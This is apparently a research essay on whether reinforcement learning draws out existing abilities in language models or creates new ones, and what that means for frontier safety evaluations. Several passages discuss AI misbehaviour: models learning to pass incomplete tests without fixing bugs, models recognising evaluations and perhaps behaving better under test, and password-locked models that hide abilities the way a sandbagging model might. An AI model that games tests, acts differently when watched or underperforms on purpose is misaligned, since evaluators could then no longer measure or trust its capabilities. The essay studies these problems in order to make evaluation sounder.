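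DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a success rate of one in 1,000 would have had about a 90 percent chance of being removed. The filter makes sense for training, since GRPO needs successes, but it removes many of the tasks that the model couldn't solve at first and could have learned to solve through RL. DeepSeek's description suggests that it applied the filter during RL, so the remaining tasks may include some that the model couldn't solve at the start.

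DeepSeek also wanted its model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. It had examples of reasoning and examples of tool use, but apparently few that combined them, so it wrote a prompt asking the model to do both. The prompted model did this unreliably, but often enough for RL to reinforce the behavior.

More recent ways of choosing tasks may bring RL closer to the limits of what a model can do. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek builds training environments from coding sessions that were highly complex or in which the model performed poorly, and from failures its employees report. But a model may still solve such tasks occasionally.

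During RL, the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and the smaller one improved from 48.7 to 65.7. Both had already practised agent tasks in mid-training, and before RL began, the larger one succeeded more often than it failed. The scores are averages over three attempts, so they don't show whether RL made any task solvable for the first time.

### Training on many environments at once

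A training run with varied environments can reward the same skill in many of them. Suppose a batch contains 1,500 groups of attempts, each from a different environment. A skill that helps in half of them gets 750 pushes in the same direction, while a trick that works in only one environment gets a single push. Random pushes partly cancel out, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of groups, so the shared skill stands out from the noise about 19 times as clearly as it would in one group.

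A frontier run might therefore develop a skill that no single environment rewards strongly enough to teach. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that adding tasks to one environment is no substitute for adding environments. More tasks improve a model's performance under one set of rules, but the model can learn to cope with rule changes by training in more environments.

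The experiments on this are encouraging, though they measure performance rather than novelty. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, and the web-search score rose from 7 to 47 percent. Most of the improvement came before 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) also found diminishing returns between 50 and 85 environments, but it used supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, so its comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that agents trained with RL in synthetic environments also did well in unfamiliar ones.

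Developers disagree about how far agent training transfers. DeepSeek trained a model with RL only on its synthetic agent tasks and found substantial gains on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not part of the training. Another DeepSeek model, trained with RL only on code and search, did not improve on these benchmarks. But Xiaomi reports in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

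The two companies used different models and tests, which could explain the disagreement. Neither result shows whether the starting model could have solved the same test problems with more attempts, so even broad transfer could come from better use of existing skills.

Variety gives less protection against a flaw that many environments share. If most coding environments have incomplete tests, a model can earn rewards in them by writing code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. Through RL, the model may then learn an effective new strategy that isn't the skill the developer wanted. An experimenter who knows every rule of a toy game can check each step for such shortcuts, but a developer with 100,000 software tasks can't inspect them all by hand.

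### A tool-use feature in a small model

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to write structured tool calls, to find what RL had changed inside the model. They used a crosscoder with some dictionary entries reserved for the RL-trained model, some for the base model, and the rest shared by both.

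They steered the RL-trained model by strengthening one of the entries reserved for it:

h′ = h + (α − 1) f w

Here h is the activation, f is how active the entry is, w is its direction, and α sets the strength. With α at 32, this one entry raised "tool correctness" by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With a standard crosscoder, a single entry gave a gain of 47.5 points, and the best result, a gain of 70 points, required 33 entries.

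The method forces entries in the reserved part of the dictionary to have no direction in the base model, whether or not the base model has something similar, so the entry's place there doesn't show that the feature was new. In a standard crosscoder of the same size, the entries that favoured the RL-trained model didn't form a separate group. Steering 38 of the shared entries also raised tool correctness by 62.5 points, so features that both models use can produce almost the same effect.

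The score is also a weak measure of skill. A response counts as correct if it names a tool from the list in the prompt, even if that tool doesn't suit the request. In the example that Shportko and colleagues print, the response before steering is a request for more details from the user. After steering, the response contains a made-up user request to split a list of numbers and a tool call to do it, which earns full marks.

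The entry responds mainly to the markers around tool calls and responses, so steering may mostly make the model more likely to write in that format. The RL-trained model could probably already do this but often failed to in this test. It scored only 19 percent before any intervention, but an average of 50 percent when the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoders' imperfect reconstructions, which are unlikely to add a skill.

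The same replacement raised the base model's score from 0 to 6.8 percent, though the model never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues think this means the models share some of the information needed to choose a tool. The crosscoders may instead have added this information, since they were trained on both models' activations on tool-use data.

The evidence favours an amplified tendency to make tool calls but doesn't settle whether the feature is new. Shportko and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the base model wholly lacked the ability, and they didn't test how well it could use tools with a better prompt, which would be easy to do. They could also add the feature's direction to the base model's activations and check whether the model starts making tool calls.

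### From synthetic tasks to real ones

Toy experiments might seem more relevant to frontier training if RL on artificial tasks improves performance on real ones. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 24 to 53 percent and its geometry score from 1 to 23 percent.

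Algorithmic puzzles presumably teach little geometry, so the model must have used geometry it had already learned. RL may have improved its general approach to problems, or just its formatting, which also earned a reward during training. Transfer to a distant subject can therefore be evidence that RL elicited existing knowledge.

Stojanovski and colleagues see evidence of an "entirely new" capability in games, where the score on a held-out task rose from 0 to 3.3 percent. With 50 problems and three runs, that is only about five correct answers. A base model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts could also easily score zero.

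Training on the mathematics puzzles raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points but Llama-3.2-3B's by only 1.1. An earlier Qwen model improved a lot with random rewards, so the experiment needs a random-reward control before this difference can be attributed to what the models learned from the puzzles.

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed another source of doubt by training on invented facts. One of their datasets describes worlds of 25 fictional people. A question might ask for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching, and the model has to find and combine the relevant facts in the prompt. They trained several small models with RL on these questions or on other synthetic problems, then tested them on questions about the real world. After training on the questions about fictional people,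 the smallest model's scores rose by 56 to 131 percent, depending on the benchmark.

They also trained models with a reward only for using the right answer format, and with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, with a maximum of 1. Both the supervised training and the RL in the table used synthetic arithmetic problems.

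| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A format reward alone produced less than half of the smaller Qwen3 model's gain. Kabra and colleagues say this is true of both Qwen3 models, but the larger one gained 0.05 from the format reward and 0.07 from RL, and these gains are too close to tell apart with standard errors of about 0.02. For a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the format reward alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.43.

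Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine knowledge, because the invented worlds share no facts with the real one. This means RL can't have taught the models the answers to the real questions. But the models may already have been able to combine facts before RL, since the experimenters didn't control whether pretraining had taught them to. Even the smallest model scored 0.36 on HotpotQA before RL. Repeated sampling from the base models would show how many of the newly solved questions they could already answer.

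The models also improved on synthetic questions that were harder than those in training, and their reasoning on real questions contained more of the correct intermediate answers. This makes it less likely that they learned only a superficial trick. But every question came with all the necessary evidence, and the models answered in a single turn without tools, so the results provide little evidence about long agent tasks.

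### Whether a held-out test shows generalization

Researchers usually test for generalization by training on some problems and testing on others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, question whether this still works for RL. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, then compared the two on the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

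(P_test − P_train) / P_test,

where P_test is the accuracy of the copy that trained on the test and P_train is the accuracy of the other copy. If seeing the test gives a large advantage, the gap should be well above zero.

With RL, training on the test problems instead of the training problems made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.8 percent on MATH before RL, 74.04 percent after RL on the training problems, and 74.00 percent after RL on the test problems. With supervised fine-tuning, it scored 42.0 percent after training on the training problems and 64.2 percent after training on the test problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen benchmark problems is no longer enough to show that RL generalizes.

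The result also fits the idea that RL mainly elicits skills a model already has, in which case the choice of mathematics training problems shouldn't matter much. Training on a tenth of the MATH training problems gave 73.6 percent, almost the full gain. However, the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, needed about half of the GSM8K training problems to get most of its improvement.

A small gap may also mean that RL had not run long enough for the model to memorize the test. The copy that trained on the MATH test still failed about a quarter of the time. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, scores on training and held-out problems were similar after 150 steps but far apart by the end.

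Chen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on problems progressively less like them. It scored 7.25 points above the base model on the most similar problems and 2.5 points below it on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the overall decline is more convincing than the negative result on the least similar problems.

They also changed the rules of some mathematics problems, for example by redefining the order of operations. The RL-trained model got 41.2 percent of the changed problems right, compared with 74.8 percent of ordinary ones. This shows it often ignored the new rules, but the main comparison doesn't include the model before RL, so we can't tell whether training made this better or worse.

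An experimenter who plants a skill should hold out more than a random selection of problems. After training a model to use an invented operation in one environment, they could test it on the same operation with different tools, or on a new operation that needs the same method. Developers could similarly hold out whole families of environments. Success on these tests would not prove that the skill was absent before RL, so the base model would need the same tests.

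### Evaluation awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an RL run aimed at improving its capabilities. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a situation is a test. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use.

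RL could have encouraged models to think about what the grader will check, without anyone intending it. Almost every training environment has a grader that determines the reward, so this habit could help a model in many of them. Adding more environments therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive.

The behaviour already existed at 2 percent, so its overall rise is amplification. The odds increased by a factor of about 13, which would take fewer than four rounds in Tsilivis and colleagues' model, where the odds double each round. At a rate of 2 percent, 200 samples would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one example. But these rates are averages across tests, so the model may have begun to recognise some kinds of test it had never recognised before.

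If the rate counts mentions in the model's written reasoning, longer reasoning could also explain part of the rise. Suppose the model originally had a 2 percent chance of mentioning a test in its reasoning, and each additional stretch of the same length has the same independent chance. If the model writes ten times as much, the chance of at least one mention rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, even though it thinks about tests no more readily than before.

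The rate also doesn't show whether the model became better at distinguishing tests from real use. If it described real conversations as tests equally often, it may just have become more likely to describe any conversation that way. Researchers could check for a new ability by training a probe on the model's activations before and after RL to distinguish tests from real use, with examples matched in topic and style. If the probe worked equally well before RL, the activations probably already contained the information and RL made the model more likely to mention it. If the probe did no better than chance before RL but worked afterwards, that would be evidence that RL had installed a new feature, provided the researchers had shown that the probe could detect a weak version of it.

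## What would justify a claim about capability elicitation

Evaluators can't repeat a frontier training run to see what more of it would do. They test the model they have and draw conclusions about what it might become. Anyone who uses toy RL results to support such conclusions relies on at least one of these claims:

- The ceiling claim: if light elicitation gets a best score of E from a model today, later RL won't raise its score above E + m, where m is a safety margin chosen in advance.
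- The already-there claim: if fine-tuning raises a model's score on a task, the model had the capability before the fine-tuning.
- The watchlist claim: if a developer tracks a fixed list of known internal features during training, at least one of them will change noticeably before the model gains a dangerous skill.

Nobody can test the ceiling claim unless it specifies the later training, including its length, rewards and tasks. Otherwise, someone could explain away any result by choosing the training run afterwards. Each of the three claims is also universal, so one sound counterexample refutes it, but even many favourable examples cannot rule out an exception.

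### Where the claims enter safety evaluation

Some AI developers publish frontier safety policies, also called frameworks, that explain how they will test for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve developers that have published one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, at which OpenAI must add safeguards. Testers try to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model by using its strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available software for running it as an agent. They should also fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still regards the result of any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

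ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. Both are right. A score shows that the model can do at least that well, but a decision to release it requires some assurance that it can't do much better. The developer has to add the ceiling claim, or something like it, to get from one to the other.

A footnote in the framework relies on a version of this claim. It covers models that OpenAI derives from an earlier model, for example by fine-tuning. If the earlier model was below the High level, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule is sensible for a small adjustment to a model's tone. After a long RL run, it works only if someone notices the increase, and a narrow new skill could easily be missed.

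In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might, and it changed its judgement after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Such revisions are to be expected if a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on capability.

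Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should warn the company when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. To choose a threshold, the company has to estimate how much a capability could grow before that assessment, which is the margin m in the ceiling claim. Google DeepMind checks models for significant changes when a post-training run ends, partly with general benchmarks. This check is better at catching broad improvement than a narrow new skill. The company may add lighter versions of its specialised tests, and test more often if progress is fast. It acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk.

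Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 entry, the company said it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer for sixfold scaling that an earlier version of the policy had mentioned. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, it explained, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also run some tests without basic elicitation methods, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best.

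Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee corrected this in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but the models were too far from the dangerous thresholds for it to matter. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but less so as models approach the thresholds. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, most thoroughly in February 2026.

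In the European Union, these judgements can also concern a regulator, so a test that badly underestimates a model is no longer only the developer's problem. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security that applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models, for example by demanding access to a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the code.

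The watchlist claim has a smaller role in current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in a model's written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI measures during training how reliably the monitors can detect it. Developers would need the watchlist claim to rely on internal features in the same way.

### Hidden capabilities planted on purpose

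To test whether elicitation works, researchers need a model with a known capability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

Under one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. The prompt mustn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

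"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. It covered programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and tried to recover the locked performance without the password. On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information.

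Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked didn't work very well. Locked models given answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. An evaluator who has only mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate a model and see no improvement from collecting more.

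Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL without good demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 solutions from each round. This method recovered most of the performance in programming and in finding errors, but worked less well in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved the mathematics problems, so RL had few successes to reinforce. When the locked behaviour was to write random tokens, RL recovered nothing.

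This result counts against using a short RL run to set a ceiling on what a model can do. The model certainly had the capability, and a password would have revealed it, but RL didn't elicit it. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have seen the same flat reward that a model without the capability would produce.

Fine-tuning might have hidden the capability only superficially, so Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models from the start of training. These small models had 18 million parameters and applied sequences of functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but that was still a small number.

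*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared methods for eliciting hidden capabilities from models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the capabilities but steering the activations could not. The newer paper reports that a different form of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction that held the capability back, and a direction found with one dataset also worked on another. The earlier failure thus came from how the researchers steered the models, and an upper limit on the models' capabilities based on that failure would have been proved wrong within about a year.

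Researchers have also built models that are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a locked model trained further so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. Many methods compare the model's locked and unlocked states, but an evaluator who had the password wouldn't need the method. The researchers instead write the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the capability, and use this as a substitute for the unlocked state.

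*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on an easily unlocked model is weak evidence for an elicitation method, because almost any method would have worked. A method that fails on an easy lock is unlikely to be reliable on a frontier model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. Password-locked models are therefore useful for ruling out elicitation methods but not for confirming them, as *SynthSAEBench* is for detectors. *Towards Robust Model Organisms* adds that researchers must check that the capability survived the locking, since otherwise they may be trying to recover something that is no longer there.

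Greenblatt and colleagues are careful about what their results cover. They trained the hidden behaviour specifically for each task, so it may have been easier to bring out than a capability that a model picked up from ordinary text. Their method also doesn't estimate what a model could gain from tools or from a very large fine-tuning run that teaches it something new. The ceiling claim is about exactly that kind of run. (A model might also deliberately do worse on tests than it can, which would make any measured ceiling too low.)

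### Why recovering a planted capability doesn't prove the already-there claim

Every password-locked model already has the hidden capability, so experiments on these models can show how often training recovers an existing capability, but not how often the same training creates one the model lacked. We need both rates to interpret a capability gain in an ordinary model.

Let H mean that the model had the capability beforehand and T that training raised its score. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the capability was already there:

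P(H | T) = P(T | H) P(H) / [P(T | H) P(H) + P(T | not H) P(not H)].

Suppose that training recovers 95 percent of hidden capabilities, and that before training we thought it as likely as not that the model already had the capability in question. If the same training would produce an absent capability only 2 percent of the time, a gain makes it 98 percent likely that the capability was already there. If it would do so 60 percent of the time, the probability is only 61 percent. The 95 percent comes from experiments on password-locked models. The chance of producing an absent capability depends on the length and content of the training, and it must be higher for a month of RL than for a single demonstration.

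The amount of information in the training data can sometimes show that training elicited a capability rather than taught it. A 300-token demonstration contains 3,000 bits, at a generous estimate of 10 bits per token. That is too little to teach a model to program, so a model that programs well afterwards must already have known most of what it needed. This argument also applies when the experimenters haven't planted the capability.

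This argument doesn't work for the RL runs, because their 32,000 attempts, each marked right or wrong, could supply up to 32,000 bits. In principle, that is enough to specify the earlier random table of 100 digits almost a hundred times over. We know that RL recovered a hidden capability in the password-locked models because the researchers built the models to hide one. If RL produced the same gain in a model of unknown history, we couldn't tell from the gain alone whether RL had recovered a capability or taught a new one.

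Picking one ordered pair from the 25 string functions that Yuan and colleagues used takes only about 9.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 625). A model that knew all the functions could therefore learn a new combination of two from very little feedback. Rapid learning is good evidence that a model already had the knowledge a task requires, but much weaker evidence that it had ever combined that knowledge.

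*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to turn this kind of reasoning into a measurement. It estimates how many bits of information about a task a model has stored in its parameters during training, and uses toy models to work out when the result indicates elicitation and when it indicates teaching. The paper notes that a hidden capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. An evaluator may therefore have to track how performance changes as the model gets more data.

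A fairly small experiment could supply the missing number, which is how often training creates a skill the model didn't already have. Researchers would take two sets of models with the same starting score, one with a locked skill and one that never learned it, and give both the same training. The second set would provide the number. In the small function models of Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, researchers could compare a model with 16 locked functions to a model that had never seen those 16. If both needed about the same number of examples, a gain from that many examples would not be evidence that a capability was already there.

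### The extrapolator's circle and transportability

Philosophers and statisticians have studied the problem of applying a result from one population to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel called one difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a chemical damages the livers of rats and we want to know if it harms people. We can use the rat result only if rats and people process the chemical similarly. But we may need to know what the chemical does in people to be sure of that, which would make the rat result unnecessary.

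Justifying the use of toy results to draw conclusions about frontier RL runs into a circularity problem. A toy result applies to a frontier model if RL affects both in the same way. The surest way to find out is to use RL to train the frontier model on a skill it is known to lack, but that experiment would make the toy one unnecessary.

Steel proposes avoiding the circle by comparing the two populations only at the stages of a process where they are likely to differ. If the liver is the only organ where rats and people process the chemical differently, a study of liver cells may be enough. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi argues that several recent methods in economics fall into the circle because they require so much information about the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone. He considers Steel's approach as a remedy.

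Howick and Aronson list further problems with relying on mechanisms in medicine. Our understanding of a mechanism is often incomplete, the mechanism may not apply outside the laboratory, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. They still recommend using such knowledge once researchers have dealt with these problems, though they think it can reduce the difficulty of extrapolation but not remove it. The same problems arise with RL. Researchers understand how GRPO uses a group of scores, but not how an update changes the features in a large model. RL with random rewards improved one family of models and often failed to improve others, which is a fair example of a mechanism behaving paradoxically.

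Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that Steel's account of causes draws heavily on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl and Bareinboim later treated the problem mathematically in *External Validity* (2015). They call a causal effect transportable if it can be worked out for a new population from experiments on the old one and observations of the new one. These are the kinds of evidence available to a developer who has run RL experiments on small models and can sample from a frontier model but hasn't yet run RL on it.

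Let x be a particular RL recipe, y the event that the trained model solves a problem, and z how often the base model solves it. Pearl writes do(x) for carrying out an intervention, here running the RL. An asterisk marks the frontier model. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)),

where the sum is over the possible values of z. The base model's success rate comes before the RL, so RL can't change it, and P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z). If toy and frontier models with the same z also respond to RL in the same way, we can replace the other unknown term with its value from the toy experiments:

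P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The first term in the sum now comes from toy experiments and the second from sampling the frontier model. In general, an effect is transportable if one can rewrite it so that the differences between the populations appear only in terms that require no experiment (*The Do-Calculus Revisited*, 2012).

The table shows how this would work with invented numbers.

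| How often the base model solves the problem | Solved after RL | Share of toy problems | Share of frontier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in 1,000 attempts | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Occasionally | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Often | 95% | 5% | 30% |

The overall success rate after RL works out to about 18 percent for the toy problems and 60 percent for the frontier problems. Applying the toy average to the frontier model would greatly underestimate its success rate, even though RL has the same effect on each kind of problem in both settings.

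The formula assumes that z captures all the differences that matter between the two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit with "selection diagrams", which show which variables affect which others and mark each variable that may behave differently in the two populations. In the example, the formula allows a marker pointing to z, but it no longer holds if another marker points directly to y, meaning that the frontier model responds differently to RL even when z is the same.

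The evidence suggests there should be such a marker. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, model size changed which style of solution RL favoured. Qu's Gemma and Qwen models also responded differently to RL after separate training on F and G. However, a finer measurement of z that counted Gemma's rare successes on the training problems might have predicted the difference.

Researchers could add the model's size, its pretraining data and other properties to z, but they can use the formula only for combinations of properties that also occur in the toy experiments. No toy model has 375 billion parameters, so the experiments can't supply P(y | do(x), z) if z includes a size that large. If researchers keep adding properties until only the frontier model matches them all, the argument becomes circular again, because only an experiment on the frontier model could supply that probability. The formula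 is useful if z needs to include only a few easy measurements, such as the base model's success rate, over a wide range of model sizes, and experiments can check whether this is so.

### Which kinds of toy result transfer

How far a toy result transfers also depends on the form of the claim.

| Form of claim | Example | What transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | RL taught a small model shortcuts it had never seen | RL can do this under some conditions |
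| Universal denial | RL never teaches a missing primitive | Very little, since other runs may differ |
| Conditional | If all attempts in a group score the same, GRPO learns nothing from the group | The whole claim, if the condition covers everything that matters |
| Quantitative threshold | A behaviour must appear in more than 1 in 232 decisions | Usually not the number, but possibly a formula behind it |

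One good example is enough to prove an existence claim. Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting model solved problems that its base model had failed 1,024 times each, which disproves the general law that RL never lets a model solve problems its base model fails in such a test. The model was tiny, but it is still a counterexample because the law covers all models. A narrower law about frontier models could still be defended, but only with evidence from frontier models. The example also doesn't show how often frontier RL has this effect.

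A single experiment can't establish that RL can never do something. Qu's models that knew only F stayed at zero, which fits the claim that RL can't supply a missing primitive. But that claim also covers longer runs, larger models and rewards for single steps, none of which Qu tested. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw no tool-switching in 90 runs, which would have seemed convincing if they hadn't also tried a larger budget.

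A conditional claim transfers well if it follows from the algorithm. The table's rule about equal scores holds whether the model has 10 million parameters or a trillion. The main risk is that a frontier recipe includes something else, such as a grader that ranks failed attempts, so that the condition no longer applies. Conditional claims that rest on experiments are less secure. Measuring a model's support before RL, as Qu proposes, predicted the outcome for all but one of the models, and that exception shows that the measurement missed something.

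Thresholds are the hardest results to transfer, because they combine many properties of an experiment into one number. For instance, the share of pretraining that a new topic needed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments may not hold for another corpus, model or RL run. A rule such as "the model learns a skill after about ten successful attempts" would be more likely to transfer, because a developer could calculate the expected number of successes for any run. Even Khatri and colleagues' scaling curves predicted results only up to about two or three times the range of the data they were fitted to, for the same model and recipe.

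The ceiling claim is a universal denial with a threshold, m, which makes it about the worst kind of claim to base on toy results. A conditional claim would be much easier to defend, for example: "If the base model succeeds less than once in a million attempts, and the training run makes fewer than 100,000 attempts at tasks where the skill could appear, rewards only complete success, and includes no easier tasks that build up to the skill, the model will probably not learn it." A developer can check or estimate each condition before training, though confirming so low a success rate by sampling alone would take millions of attempts.

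The watchlist claim is also true only if no dangerous skill ever develops without affecting the listed features. One toy run in which a planted skill appeared while those features stayed flat would refute it as a general rule. To support it, researchers would have to estimate how often the list misses a skill. If independent teams planted 60 different skills and the monitors detected all of them, the miss rate would probably be below 5 percent, but only for skills like the ones the teams chose to plant.

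### A study that could justify extrapolation

The following design and its numbers are illustrative. The study would test whether a rule learned from small models predicts what RL does to larger ones.

The researchers invent an operator, ⊗, that turns one of 12 letters and one of 10 digits into a four-digit number. They draw all 120 answers at random, so C ⊗ 7 might be 5082. They set aside 20 answers as demonstrations and divide the other 100 into four groups of 25. Then they take open models of about 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters from the same family and continue their pretraining on ordinary text mixed with sentences about ⊗. Each of these 100 answers appears 0, 1, 10 or 100 times, depending on its group. The researchers also teach a separate copy of each model all 100 answers, then train it to give them only when the prompt contains a password.

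Before RL, they calculate the probability that each model gives to each correct answer. If the model must answer immediately, this is the product of the probabilities of a few tokens, so they don't need to draw millions of samples. They also try light elicitation by fine-tuning a spare copy of each model on the 20 demonstrations. Since the answers are random, the demonstrations contain no information about the other 100. If accuracy on those 100 rises, the model must already have learned some of them. For the answers that the text never gave, accuracy should stay at about 1 in 10,000.

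The researchers then run RL on the 100 questions, three times for each model and reward. One reward requires all four digits to be correct, while the other gives a quarter of the credit for each correct digit. They save the model after 128,000, 1.28 million and 12.8 million attempts, and keep the update size constant so the schedule can't cause a plateau. For an answer the model can only guess, the expected number of successes is as follows.

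| Total attempts | Attempts per question | Expected fully correct guesses | Chance of at least one | Expected guesses with the first digit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1,280 | 0.13 | 12% | 128 |
| 1.28 million | 12,800 | 1.3 | 72% | 1,280 |
| 12.8 million | 128,000 | 12.8 | Over 99.9% | 12,800 |

With the stricter reward, the shortest run will seldom contain a success for these answers, while the longest will contain about a dozen for each. If the reward gives credit for single digits, even the shortest run will contain plenty of rewarded attempts to learn from. The same missing knowledge should therefore look impossible to teach under one combination of budget and reward and fairly easy to teach under another.

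The results from the two smaller models give a curve for each reward, showing how likely a model is to learn an answer given its expected number of successes. The researchers publish these curves and their predictions for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models before training those models with RL. The claim is that size matters only through the expected number of successes, or, in Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, that no marker points directly to y.

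The researchers also state in advance what would refute the claim. Suppose the curve predicts that, in the shortest run with the stricter reward, the largest model will learn at most 10 percent of the answers it has never seen. If it learns at least 8 of the 25 in all three runs, the claim is false. If the true rate were 10 percent, the model would learn 8 or more by chance in about 1 of 440 runs, assuming it learns each answer independently. Frontier developers would then need to correct the curve for model size before using it, and two new sizes might not be enough to find the correction.

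Control runs would guard against other explanations. In one set, rewards are random, and accuracy on the unseen answers should not improve. In another, the model gets the same number of attempts at ordinary arithmetic in the same format, which shows how much general practice helps. The researchers also test every model on a second table of random answers that it has never been rewarded for. Any improvement on that table would mean the test measures something other than knowledge of ⊗.

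The study would also test the ceiling and already-there claims. If light elicitation left the unseen answers at 1 in 10,000 and RL then taught the model most of them, any ceiling with a modest margin would have failed for that run. The already-there claim would also be false as a general rule, because the model could not have known answers that were not in its training data. The locked copies would show whether any measurement before RL can distinguish hidden answers from absent ones.

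To test the watchlist claim, a separate team would choose a list of features before RL begins. It would then receive readings of those features from 48 runs, half rewarded for ⊗ and half for ordinary arithmetic. Without being told the split, the team would try to identify which runs were rewarded for ⊗. A team that guessed would label 32 or more runs correctly about 1.5 percent of the time. If the team did no better than chance, and the models rewarded for ⊗ had learned it, the result would show that known features can miss a new skill. A good result would be less informative, since learning random answers may leave different traces from learning a skill such as hacking.

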